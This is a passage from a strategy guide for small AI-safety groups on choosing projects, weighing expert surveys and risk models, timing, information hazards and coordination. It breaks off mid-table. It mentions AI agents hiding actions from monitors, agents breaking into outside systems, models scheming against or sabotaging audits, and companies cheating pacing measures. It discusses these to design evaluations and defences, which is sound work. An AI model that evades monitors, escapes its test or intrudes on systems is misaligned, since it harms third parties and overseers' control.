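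If the group could find out for certain whether governments would allow the device, it would build it in the 30% of cases where they would and work on security otherwise. The expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 units. If the inquiry costs $300,000, a tenth of the budget, and the remaining money achieves nine tenths as much, the group would still end up with 5.85 units, more than the 5 it would get from security work alone. It could pay up to about $690,000 for a certain answer before it would do better without one.

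Interviews with officials could give the wrong answer. If they were right 80% of the time, the group could expect 5.64 units before the cost of the interviews and 5.08 after it, so the interviews would barely be worth doing. At 70% accuracy, the expected value after that cost drops to 4.69 units, and the group would do better to skip the interviews and start work on security.

Now suppose the device would be worth only 4 units even with permission. The staff wouldn't choose it whatever a study found, so even a free and perfect study would be worthless for this decision. A group can check for this in an afternoon by writing down each result a study might produce and what the group would do next. If it would do the same thing in every case, it doesn't need the study to make the decision.

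80,000 Hours and Forethought both see extra value in trying problems that hardly anyone has worked on, because such a problem could turn out to be easier than people think. A pilot project can therefore be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. But most of that extra value comes from what other people do with the findings, so the group has to publish its failures as well as its successes.

### What experts recommend

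A group that can't estimate these factors itself might ask specialists. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* did this in October and November 2022 for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The researchers sent it to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable, and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about money going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a single project. They also gave their theories of victory, their estimates of the risk, and when they expected AI to transform society.

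MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) described these questions in a public forum post but gave no results there. They put a summary in a separate folder with rules about sharing, and later opened the folder to anyone with the link. The answers date from around the release of ChatGPT, so a group choosing projects today should treat them as a historical record.

*New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported the views of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The experts overwhelmingly supported many safety practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside audits. Such broad support is useful to someone lobbying for all of these practices, but it doesn't help a group that has to choose one to work on.

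O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to rank 105 areas of technical work. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate the areas, and 53 did so. Respondents rated only areas they knew, scoring their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for each area's "promise".

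| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
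| Finding hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 3.57 (7) | 3.50 (6) | 12.50 |

The survey avoids counting neglectedness twice, because its tractability question already covers what a fixed sum of new money would do. But the order of its leading areas means little, because it depends on very few people's ratings. If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting had given it 4 instead of 5, forecasting would have dropped from first to third.

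The broader pattern is more believable. Experts preferred practical tests and monitoring to theory, and the five areas they agreed on most all involved evaluation, monitoring or detection. They rated several kinds of security work as important but hard to advance with $10 million. But O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited people whose papers they had used as examples of each area, and people may well think highly of their own subject. For the same reason, it is less impressive that 52 of the 53 experts found at least one area both important and tractable.

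Experts disagreed widely about monitoring and verification in hardware, the example group's kind of project. Its average scores were middling, but the variance was about 1.9 on both questions, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 for finding hidden capabilities. Some specialists evidently think well of such projects and others think little of them. Calling a few people on each side might take less effort than any other research the group could do, and is more likely to change its plans.

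The scores would mislead a group that used them without adjustment. The threshold for importance was 100 deaths, so an area that prevents industrial accidents could score as high as one that prevents extinction. A $10 million grant is more than three years of the example group's budget. One respondent worried that better forecasting of capabilities could help companies build more capable AI, a harm the scores don't account for. Twenty-nine areas received too few ratings to rank, including tests of whether AI can automate AI research and ways to limit the concentration of power.

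Other experts would have ranked concentration of power near the top. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) consulted 29 European policymakers, academics and other specialists in two rounds in mid-2024. Concentration of power was the danger to democratic societies that most concerned them, chosen by 55% in the first round. Several said they worried more about near- and medium-term risks than about existential risk. The experts also thought some of the policies they most wanted, such as giving citizens a greater say, were less likely to happen. A group comparing projects needs to know what experts think is likely as well as what they think is desirable.

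### High risk can make safety work less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that high existential risk can make reducing that risk less valuable because, as in Tarsney's model, a later catastrophe can cancel the benefit of preventing an earlier one. This challenges the way people usually estimate scale, since those who think existential risk is very high tend to conclude that reducing it must be very valuable.

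In a simple version of his argument, every century of civilisation has the same value and the same risk, r. A civilisation that is sure to survive this century can then expect to last 1/r centuries, counting this one.

| Risk in each century | Expected centuries if this one is safe | Value of cutting this century's risk by 1 percentage point | Value of removing all of this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
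| 1% | 100 | 1 century | 1 century |
| 20% | 5 | 0.05 centuries | 1 century |
| 50% | 2 | 0.02 centuries | 1 century |

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth twenty times as much in a world with 1% risk as in one with 20%. Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century in every row of the table. That is a lot, but far less than the astronomical value longtermists often claim for such work.

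The usual reply is that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, humanity can expect 1,000 more centuries if it survives this one, so removing this century's risk adds 200 expected centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, that gain falls to about 28. Thorstad doubts that there are good grounds to expect the risk to fall both steeply and soon.

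People who expect superintelligence have a specific reason to think civilisation could become safer, since an aligned system might protect it from other dangers. The value of preventing a catastrophe now would then depend heavily on what superintelligence does afterwards, and someone who doubts it would provide that protection should value survival work less. This argument doesn't affect the case for protecting people alive today.

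Thorstad's model can also help a group choose between two safety projects. If the risk stays at 20% per century, a project that lowers it by one percentage point in this century alone adds 0.05 centuries. A permanent reduction of the same size adds about 0.26 centuries, more than five times as much. A lasting inspection agency could therefore be worth much more than a one-off fix that lowers risk by the same amount this century.

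### Acting on tiny probabilities

In the worked estimate, the study had a 7.5 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Critics of expected value fear that someone who acts on chances this small will end up acting on absurd ones. For example, a person could claim that a ritual has a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ future lives. The ritual would then save ten billion lives in expectation, more than nearly every sensible project.

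Ignoring chances below some threshold, the obvious remedy, can rule out studies that would matter in combination. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the group would drop its study. A thousand groups with similar studies would drop theirs too, although together the studies might lower the risk by about 0.75 of a percentage point, at a cost of $300 million. Likewise, it would be odd to conclude that nobody should vote because no single vote is likely to decide an election.

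There is also a deeper puzzle about trading probability for lives saved. A group that could save a thousand people for certain might be offered the chance to save ten times as many, in return for a 1% cut in the current probability of success. Refusing seems unreasonable, and so does refusing the same offer again. But accepting it a thousand times reduces the chance of saving anyone to about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who rejects that gamble has to refuse one of the offers leading to it, and nobody has found one that seems natural to refuse.

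A group can protect itself from the worst cases without solving the puzzle if it first counts only people alive now, as it could with Tarsney's estimates. By that measure, the study would save the equivalent of 60,000 lives for $300,000, or $5 each. The same money spent on vitamin A supplements would save about 100 lives. The case for the study therefore doesn't depend on an astronomical number of future people. But $5 a life is so low that the staff have another reason to doubt their inputs.

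It also helps to check what a small probability is based on. The study's 0.75% chance of making any difference depends on ordinary events, such as an official reading a report, and the group can compare the estimated chances of these events with its own record. No evidence could show that the ritual's one in 10²⁰ should have been one in 10⁴⁰. 80,000 Hours doesn't simply follow its scores, because a model that leaves something out can give worse answers than common sense.

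### Dividing a budget between worldviews

Funders can also limit the influence of huge numbers by splitting their money between worldviews, meaning sets of beliefs about values and evidence that tend to go together. Coefficient Giving calls this worldview diversification.

Suppose a funder gives a 20% chance to a worldview that cares mainly about the long run and 80% to one that cares mainly about people alive now. Under the first, $1 million spent on AI safety is worth 1,000 units and the same sum spent on health is worth 1. Under the second, AI safety is worth 0 and health 100. Weighted by these probabilities, AI safety is worth 200 and health about 80, so a funder who maximised expected value would put everything into AI safety. A funder who split the money in proportion to the probabilities would give AI safety 20%.

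The first method is very sensitive to guesses about the size of the future. If the 1,000 were a billion, AI safety would get all the money even if the funder thought the long-run worldview had only a one in a million chance of being right. Splitting by credence would give AI safety $1 in every million. Splitting also avoids having to convert one worldview's units into the other's, which nobody knows how to do.

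Splitting the budget can be wasteful, however. Suppose a third project is 90% as valuable under each worldview as that worldview's favourite. Spending the whole budget on it would achieve 90% of the greatest possible value under either worldview. The split achieves about 20% under the long-run worldview and 80% under the other, so it is worse than the third project under both.

A funder with hundreds of grants can divide its budget between worldviews more easily than the example group can divide ten people, so the group would do better to look for work like that third project. Research on securing AI models could qualify, because a stolen model could help criminals attack hospitals next year and also let a reckless developer catch up with a careful one.

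## What should a group do now, and what should wait?

Once the ten-person example group has found a few projects that look worthwhile, it must decide whether to start one or keep studying the options. In 2026, governments and AI companies made several commitments whose details outsiders might still influence, and the group could miss its chance to do so if it spends another year studying.

### When to stop studying

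Rozendal and colleagues argue that strategy research should currently take priority over other research on existential risk. They think it is most useful when people in a field know roughly what they want to achieve and don't expect to change their minds about that, but don't yet know how to achieve it.

They model the total value of each level of research as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Strategy research starts slowly because people haven't yet settled their values, separated the questions or agreed on terms. It speeds up once answers about values rule out irrelevant questions and each good study suggests several more studies. It slows again when researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable, and the rest are very hard or depend on facts nobody has yet. By then, another year of tactics research is worth more than another year of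 strategy research.

Under this model, a newcomer should look at how steep the curve is now. Suppose the first ten researcher-years of strategy work produce 5 units of value, the next ten produce 40, and the ten after that would produce 10. After twenty researcher-years, strategy has produced 45 units, but newcomers should choose tactics if ten researcher-years there would produce more than 10. Rozendal and colleagues would still keep some people at every level, because a trained moral philosopher may do more good in philosophy than in treaty design.

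Their other argument for study is that people who act without a strategy can do lasting harm. A group that approaches the wrong officials, or approaches the right ones clumsily, could make governments less likely to take existential risk seriously. A strategy paper is less likely to do direct harm, because its advice is general and others can correct it before anyone acts on it.

One weakness of the S-curve model is that a slow year looks much the same at the bottom of the curve as at the top. Few results could mean that the field needs more time, or that it has run out of ideas it can find. The participant who suspected the latter told Convergence that it could disprove this by producing valuable strategy research within a few years. Convergence's later work on theories of victory mostly compares routes that other people had proposed, which fits the participant's suspicion. MacAskill's case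 for flourishing is a better candidate for a big new consideration, though much of it concerns values.

People also learn things by acting that they can't learn at a desk. Rozendal and colleagues accept that it is hard to judge how receptive officials are without meeting them. They first wrote that *interacting* with the world is risky under strategic uncertainty, but after a reader objected, Rozendal said they should have written "affecting" or "changing". A researcher who spends a month watching how a ministry handles AI incidents takes little risk compared with one who persuades the ministry to rewrite its policy. Rozendal also pointed out that companies can check their strategies against their profits, while existential-risk groups have no such signal. Small, low-risk actions are one of their few ways to get feedback.

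Delay matters more if advanced AI may come soon. Rozendal and colleagues conceded that acting on a best guess would make more sense if it came early, but they were reluctant to assume that it would. In November 2026, after METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said there was a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *AI #194* but thinks many people have revised their forecasts too far.

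Whether to act now or wait depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how likely the opportunity is to disappear. Suppose a move is 70% likely to do 10 units of good and 30% likely to do 10 units of harm. Acting now is worth 7 − 3 = 4 units on average. If six months of study would settle whether the move would help, the group could wait and act only if it would. That is worth 7 units on average if the opportunity is still there. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of losing the opportunity in those six months is below about 43%.

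If the group could undo most of the damage, a mistake would do 2 units of harm instead of 10. Acting now would then be worth 7 − 0.6 = 6.4 units, and waiting would be better only if the chance of losing the opportunity were below about 9%.

### A procedure for choosing moves

The example group could choose its next moves like this:

1. It prefers moves that it can take back. It can withdraw a draft standard and publish a better one, but it can't make a minister forget a claim that superintelligence will decide the balance of power.
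2. It prefers moves that help on several routes to safety. A way to check what a data centre is doing would help enforce a halt, and it would also help inspectors under a deal like Plan A.
3. Among the moves that remain, it starts with those that have a closing window. If a company will settle the terms of a contract in March, advice that arrives in June is worth much less.
4. It writes down which events would make it change the plan, with dates.
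5. It checks every publication for information hazards before releasing it.

A group can easily mistake an event for a deadline, and if it reacts to every summit it will finish little. Before rushing work to inform a decision, the staff should be able to name who will make the decision and roughly when. They should also ask that person, or someone close to them, whether help would be welcome.

### Screening for information hazards

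Research meant to reduce a danger can increase it. Rozendal and colleagues warn that a map of possible catastrophes could inspire malicious or careless people, and that publishing a plan could help opponents obstruct it. They generally advise against publicly identifying conflicts with another party unless that party already knows about the group and its plans. Research that exaggerates uncertainty can also do harm if it holds back careful people while careless ones go ahead.

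Before publishing, the staff could ask what the text would let a hostile reader do that they can't do already, and how soon that reader would probably have worked it out alone. They could also ask whether defenders would still benefit from a version without the dangerous details. Nobody can unpublish a finding once people have copied it, so if the staff are unsure whether a draft is safe to publish, they should first send it to a few outside specialists and to whoever can fix the problem.

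A recent review of OpenAI shows both a benefit and a drawback of this caution. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. Publishing a full description before OpenAI repaired the flaw might have helped someone exploit it.

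But OpenAI could also remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a deletion protected the public or the company. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. A group that agrees to keep details secret should at least insist on the right to say that it has withheld something and why.

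### What opened up in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing such methods voluntarily. A small group could help by working out what to measure and how inspectors would detect cheating.

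OpenAI has since offered part of an answer. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the company published data on how well successive models predict text, invited other companies to do the same, and proposed using the results to measure pace. By 4 December, Amodei had published a second essay on pacing, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197* as a five-part plan for legislation.

In September, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised to match the pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants.

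In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Outsiders could therefore propose which terms would make an evaluator independent.

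The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September raises the same question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the accord commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls, and that the new programme supports this commitment. An Illinois law will require audits from 2028, so somebody has to decide what a competent audit includes, and the terms that companies accept now could become the starting point for that decision.

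The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters he hoped it would produce, among other things, shared methods for testing advanced models and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

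Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, while The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and described new American limits on technology exports. A small group could write concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or worsens a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that such scenarios were lacking.

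### Trying to cheat a pacing measure

The measure OpenAI proposed is called perplexity. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10. A lower number means better prediction, so governments or companies could agree to limit how fast perplexity falls.

Companies could honestly report different perplexities for models that predict text equally well. Suppose one model divides a test passage into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 10. Another model gives the whole passage the same probability but divides it into 80 longer pieces. Its perplexity is 10¹·²⁵, or about 17.8, so it looks much weaker. Inspectors could solve this by measuring prediction per character. Later training would be harder to account for, because it can make a model much better at research or computer hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company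 could also leave its best model out of the comparison.

Three of the example group's engineers could spend six months trying to cheat the measure with small, freely available models. They would publish the tricks that inspectors can catch and show the others privately to people designing the measure. The work would be useful even if everybody rejected perplexity, because any agreement on pace needs a measure that companies can't easily fake.

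Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a list from March 2026, suggests a related project in which an AI system would act as a trusted intermediary. It would read a company's secret records and tell the other parties only whether the company had kept its word. Both sides would need confidence that nobody had tampered with the system, and the engineers could test that too.

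Some would start elsewhere. Forethought ranks its eight ideas roughly by enthusiasm and puts tools for coordination sixth, though it says some of its staff would choose or order the ideas differently. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so the group can't count on a treaty that would use its results. But companies could adopt a measure without a treaty, and the example group's engineers are better suited to this work than to most of Forethought's other ideas.

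### Drafting terms for outside evaluators

The four organisations inside OpenAI are working under different terms. The clearest comparison is between METR and Redwood's summer review and the new review by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size and length of the new review, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the review's publication terms.

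| | METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | Apollo Research, announced in November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two | Six |
| Length | Three weeks | Four months |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Pre-approved staff, or others if OpenAI knows |
| Public results | A broad summary | Two reports |
| Deletions | Evaluators couldn't disclose them independently | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

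Apollo's terms are better in several ways. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to delete a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

Two of the example group's staff could spend three months collecting terms like these, asking evaluators which ones caused trouble, and drafting a model contract. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* already lists what a test report should disclose, including the system tested, the tools available to it, and the checks on the results. The contract would add rules on who chooses the questions, whom the evaluators may interview, and what they may publish.

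Who chooses the interviewees affects whether evaluators learn about a problem. Suppose 3 of 100 employees know about a serious one. If evaluators choose 10 people at random, they have a 27% chance of reaching at least one of the three, and if they choose 50, the chance is 88%. If the company chooses, it can make the chance zero. A useful clause might therefore let evaluators pick some interviewees at random and keep their names from managers.

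Companies will resist some of these terms because they worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Other critics object to the whole approach. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Someone who agrees with her might say that better evaluations only make a reckless company look responsible, which could happen if a favourable report includes little about its limits. But enforcing a ban would also require inspectors who can work inside a company without depending on it, so the contract would be useful under a ban too.

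The group can easily revise a draft contract, and the best time to offer one is soon. If Apollo's four months began with its announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027, and OpenAI may then reconsider its terms. A draft offered in February could still influence those terms.

### Examining safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has begun to prepare them for training, and says that the outside assessments will complement them. Apollo will test four claims that such an argument could rely on:

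- Training did not reward the model for undermining human control.
- Strong tests do not provoke it to do so.
- It has not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using it.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The fourth claim is meant to protect against one of the others being false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model tries to undermine control, and monitors would miss 20% of such attempts. The chance of an undetected attempt is then 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. But a model that is clever enough to behave well in tests may also be good at hiding its reasoning. If monitors would miss 80% of such a model's attempts, the chance rises to 8%. Treating the protections as independent would therefore understate the risk by a factor of four.

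One researcher could look for hidden connections like this without access to a company's secrets. Another test, which Forethought suggests, is to build a model with a secret loyalty and see whether it can sabotage an audit of its goals. The example group could try this on a small model, although an audit that worked there might not work on a much more capable system.

People at MIRI have reason to doubt safety cases, since Barnett and Scher say nobody knows how to inspect the goals a system has acquired. A safety case would then rest mainly on how the system behaves, and a long document might give managers more confidence than the evidence justifies. The best reply is that the company would probably train the system anyway, and outsiders can criticise a written argument more easily than a private assurance. The group should wait for Apollo's first report before committing more than one person,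 because the report will show what evidence OpenAI is willing to share.

### Incident scenarios for Washington and Beijing

The group could answer Liao's request by writing a dozen short scenarios for the planned warning channel. In one, an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese hospital's computers. Officials in Beijing can't tell whether it is an accident or an attack. The questions would be who should call whom, how soon, and what the Americans would have to reveal before the Chinese could believe them. This scenario has some precedent, since ITPro reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face over the summer and that later disclosures included the hacking of an Australian government website.

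The work would add detail to the accident-reporting procedure the example group has already considered. It would take one researcher a few months, with help from retired officials, and would be useful whether governments wanted a halt, a joint project or only fewer misunderstandings. The scenarios should use invented weaknesses so they don't give attackers a list of real ones.

The scenarios may go unused. Military planners may already have better ones that they can't publish. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes relations between the two countries as fragile. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but that is too soon for new work to influence the meeting. The researcher should spend the first two weeks finding out who is responsible for the channel and whether they want outside help, and stop if nobody wants it.

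### What can wait

Forethought's favourite idea is an organisation that tests the character of AI systems, for example whether they are honest and when they refuse to help someone seize power. Forethought's researchers are already working on the subject, so the example group would add less there than in a neglected field. People who think current systems can hide their goals would also question whether good behaviour in a test reveals much.

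Forethought's next idea is to get AI to do high-level strategy research three to six months sooner. That could be very valuable if events move quickly, but the training data would probably require dozens of times more human ratings than an existing dataset contains. Forethought also wants people to be ready to spend well over $100 million on running the systems, which is more than 33 years of the example group's budget. The group could contribute some difficult test questions and leave the rest to a larger organisation.

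An institute for space governance can wait longer. Forethought itself is much less confident about this idea, because space may become important only late in the development of superintelligence.

Forethought proposes a coalition of AI researchers who would refuse to work for companies that cross agreed limits. It would need to form before AI can do the researchers' jobs, because they will then lose most of their bargaining power. But Forethought warns that the coalition could backfire, and thinks a former AI researcher should lead it, perhaps with an experienced campaigner. The example group has neither, so it would do better to tell suitable people about the idea than to start the coalition itself.

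The group could therefore put three people on pacing measures, two on evaluators' terms, one on safety cases and one on incident scenarios. The other three would continue testing the device for monitoring data centres. Before they start, the staff could agree on events that would change this plan:

| Event | Change |
|---|---|
| By April 2027, no evaluator or company has commented on the draft contract | Its two authors move to pacing measures |
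| By July 2027, the engineers can cheat every version of the perplexity measure | They publish that result and study ways to monitor chips instead |
| Apollo's first report contains too little evidence to check the claims | The work on safety cases stops |
| The US–China dialogue breaks down | The scenario researcher offers the work to other governments or stops |
| A government asks for help verifying a limit on AI development | Everyone with relevant skills moves to that |

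Someone outside each project should check whether these events have happened, because the project's staff may be reluctant to admit it is time to stop.

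## How should a group coordinate with other organisations?

Other organisations may be planning the same work as the ten-person example group. Two of the group's staff plan to spend three months writing a model contract for outside evaluators, at a cost of about $150,000. If three other nonprofits do the same, the four groups will spend about $600,000 on work that one of them could have done. A second draft might catch mistakes in the first, but a fourth would add little.

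Coordination can prevent other losses too. Every group may skip a dull but necessary job because each assumes someone else is doing it. Groups can also undo one another's work, as when one tells a senator that outside evaluators make a ban unnecessary and another tells her that evaluators only make companies look responsible. And one rash group can harm everybody, for instance by publishing a way to hide a training run from inspectors.

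### Jobs that nobody owns

Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities proposes a small team for a job that groups tend to leave to others. The team would study how the situation could change over about five years, for example if war broke out between the United States and China. It would ask organisations how they would respond to each change, look for recurring gaps, and report them to people who could fill them.

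Buhl suspects that this analysis is an undersupplied public good, because it helps the field as a whole more than it helps whoever pays for it. Suppose a study costs $300,000 and is worth $100,000 to each of ten groups. No group would buy it alone, although it would be worth $1 million to all ten together. They could pay $30,000 each, or a shared funder could pay for it.

She spent only about 20 hours on the research and has reservations about the idea. The people best qualified to run such a team probably have better options. ALERT, an earlier scheme to keep a team of reservists ready for major emergencies, was looking for a founder in 2022 but never launched. She also considered asking organisations to agree in advance on who would make decisions in a crisis, but thought it would be very difficult to get them to sign up. Groups will probably be much more willing to share information than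 control.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several well-meaning groups can each take a step that affects all of them, and each acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Harmful steps then happen too often, even if nobody is selfish and the groups' estimates are right on average. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

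Suppose five groups have discovered the same way to evade inspectors, and publishing it would do harm. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication would do good. The chance that all five stay quiet is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten groups, it rises to 65%.

In a mathematical model of the unilateralist's curse, each group's estimate of a step's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each group has a 16% chance of thinking the step is good. With four groups, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The curse is worst for mildly harmful steps, because a small error is enough to make them look good.

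Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Leo Szilard faced the same problem in 1939, when he tried to keep the chain reaction secret and failed because one team refused.

The groups could avoid the curse by agreeing on who decides, but some rules create the opposite error. In the table, each of five groups has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a step, whether the step is good or harmful.

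| Rule | Chance that a harmful step happens | Chance that a good step doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may act alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| One group decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any group may veto | 0.001% | 41% |

A veto protects against rash acts but also lets the most pessimistic group block good ones. A treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it has this weakness, and so does the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions.

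The majority vote looks excellent partly because the table assumes that the groups make mistakes independently, which is unlikely in such a small field. If all five groups always made the same mistake, every rule in the table would fail 10% of the time.

Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues note that some groups may have judged a technology too dangerous and never learned to build it. If only groups able to build it can vote, these sceptics have no say. The public may have a stronger claim to be heard than any of the groups, since it would bear most of the harm.

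It makes sense for groups to talk before they vote, because one may know something that would change everyone's mind. But a group may not know who else has made the discovery, and asking around by describing a dangerous method could spread it. If the group can't talk to the others, it can ask itself whether most of them would approve. How well this works depends on how accurately it can guess their views.

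A group can also demand stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model, good and harmful steps are equally common, and a group that alone can act should do so if it estimates the step's value to be above zero. If four groups could act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 1. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of the four takes a step worth −1 from about 50% to 9%, while a step worth +1 still happens 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't afflict every kind of agent, and these figures support that, because groups that allow for the curse suffer much less from it.

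This caution conflicts with the usual advice to look for neglected work. If several capable groups have known about an opportunity for a year and not pursued it, they may have been too busy, or they may have seen a danger. The quickest way to find out which is to ask them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history favours people who act without permission, and it quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that the record doesn't clearly support their advice. Their own example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They add that past scholars may have been too timid for other reasons, in which case the curse would have partly corrected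 this.

A group has the most reason to defer to others when a step is hard to reverse and would harm many people. It has little reason to defer when it wants to publish criticism of a company's safety claims, because critics who needed the approval of every group that works with the company might never publish.

### Who gets the credit?

Suppose the example group builds a monitoring device and another group persuades a company to let inspectors install it. The result is worth 100 units, and none of it would have happened if either group had not taken part, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100. If both groups claim their full impact, they claim 200 units in total for a result worth 100.

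Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a measure from game theory under which the participants' shares always add up to the total. A group's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the participants could join. Whichever of the two groups joins first adds nothing and the other adds 100, so each gets 50.

Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so each had a counterfactual impact of roughly zero, while Shapley values give each half the credit. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. If ten people release the same dangerous AI model and one release would have done all the damage, each can say the damage would have happened anyway, but Shapley values assign a tenth of it to each person.

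The choice of measure can change what people do. In another of his examples, two donors with $1,000 each can either jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units or separately fund two $1,000 projects worth 10 units each. Each donor's counterfactual impact is 15 for the shared project and 10 for a separate one. Donors who maximise counterfactual impact would therefore share the large project, even though the separate projects would produce 20 units in total instead of 15. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the shared project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who maximise Shapley value would choose the separate projects.

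Shapley values can mislead a donor whose partner has already paid. If one donor has irrevocably given $1,000 to the large project, the other can complete it and produce 15 units, or fund a separate project and produce 10. Completing the large project is clearly better, but a donor who still counted it at its Shapley value of 7.5 would fund the separate one.

They can also encourage duplication. Suppose another group will certainly write a security standard worth 30 units, and nobody else will write a set of incident scenarios worth 10. If the example group writes the standard too, it could claim half the credit, or 15, but it would add nothing.

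| Decision | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Whether to start a project when other groups have settled their plans | Counterfactual impact |
| Which projects several groups should choose together | The total value of each combination |
| How to divide a prize or judge past contributions | Shapley values |

Even for dividing credit, Shapley values depend on who counts as one participant. If the group that negotiated access lists its four essential departments separately, each of the five participants gets 20 units, and that group's share rises from 50 to 80. A funder that used Shapley values to reward groups would need to fix the list of participants in advance.

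### Dividing the work

It can make sense for a group to do a job even if another organisation is better at it. In this invented example, a large institute is better than the example group at both testing monitoring devices and briefing officials.

| | Device tests per month | Briefings per month |
|---|---|---|
| Example group | 2 | 2 |
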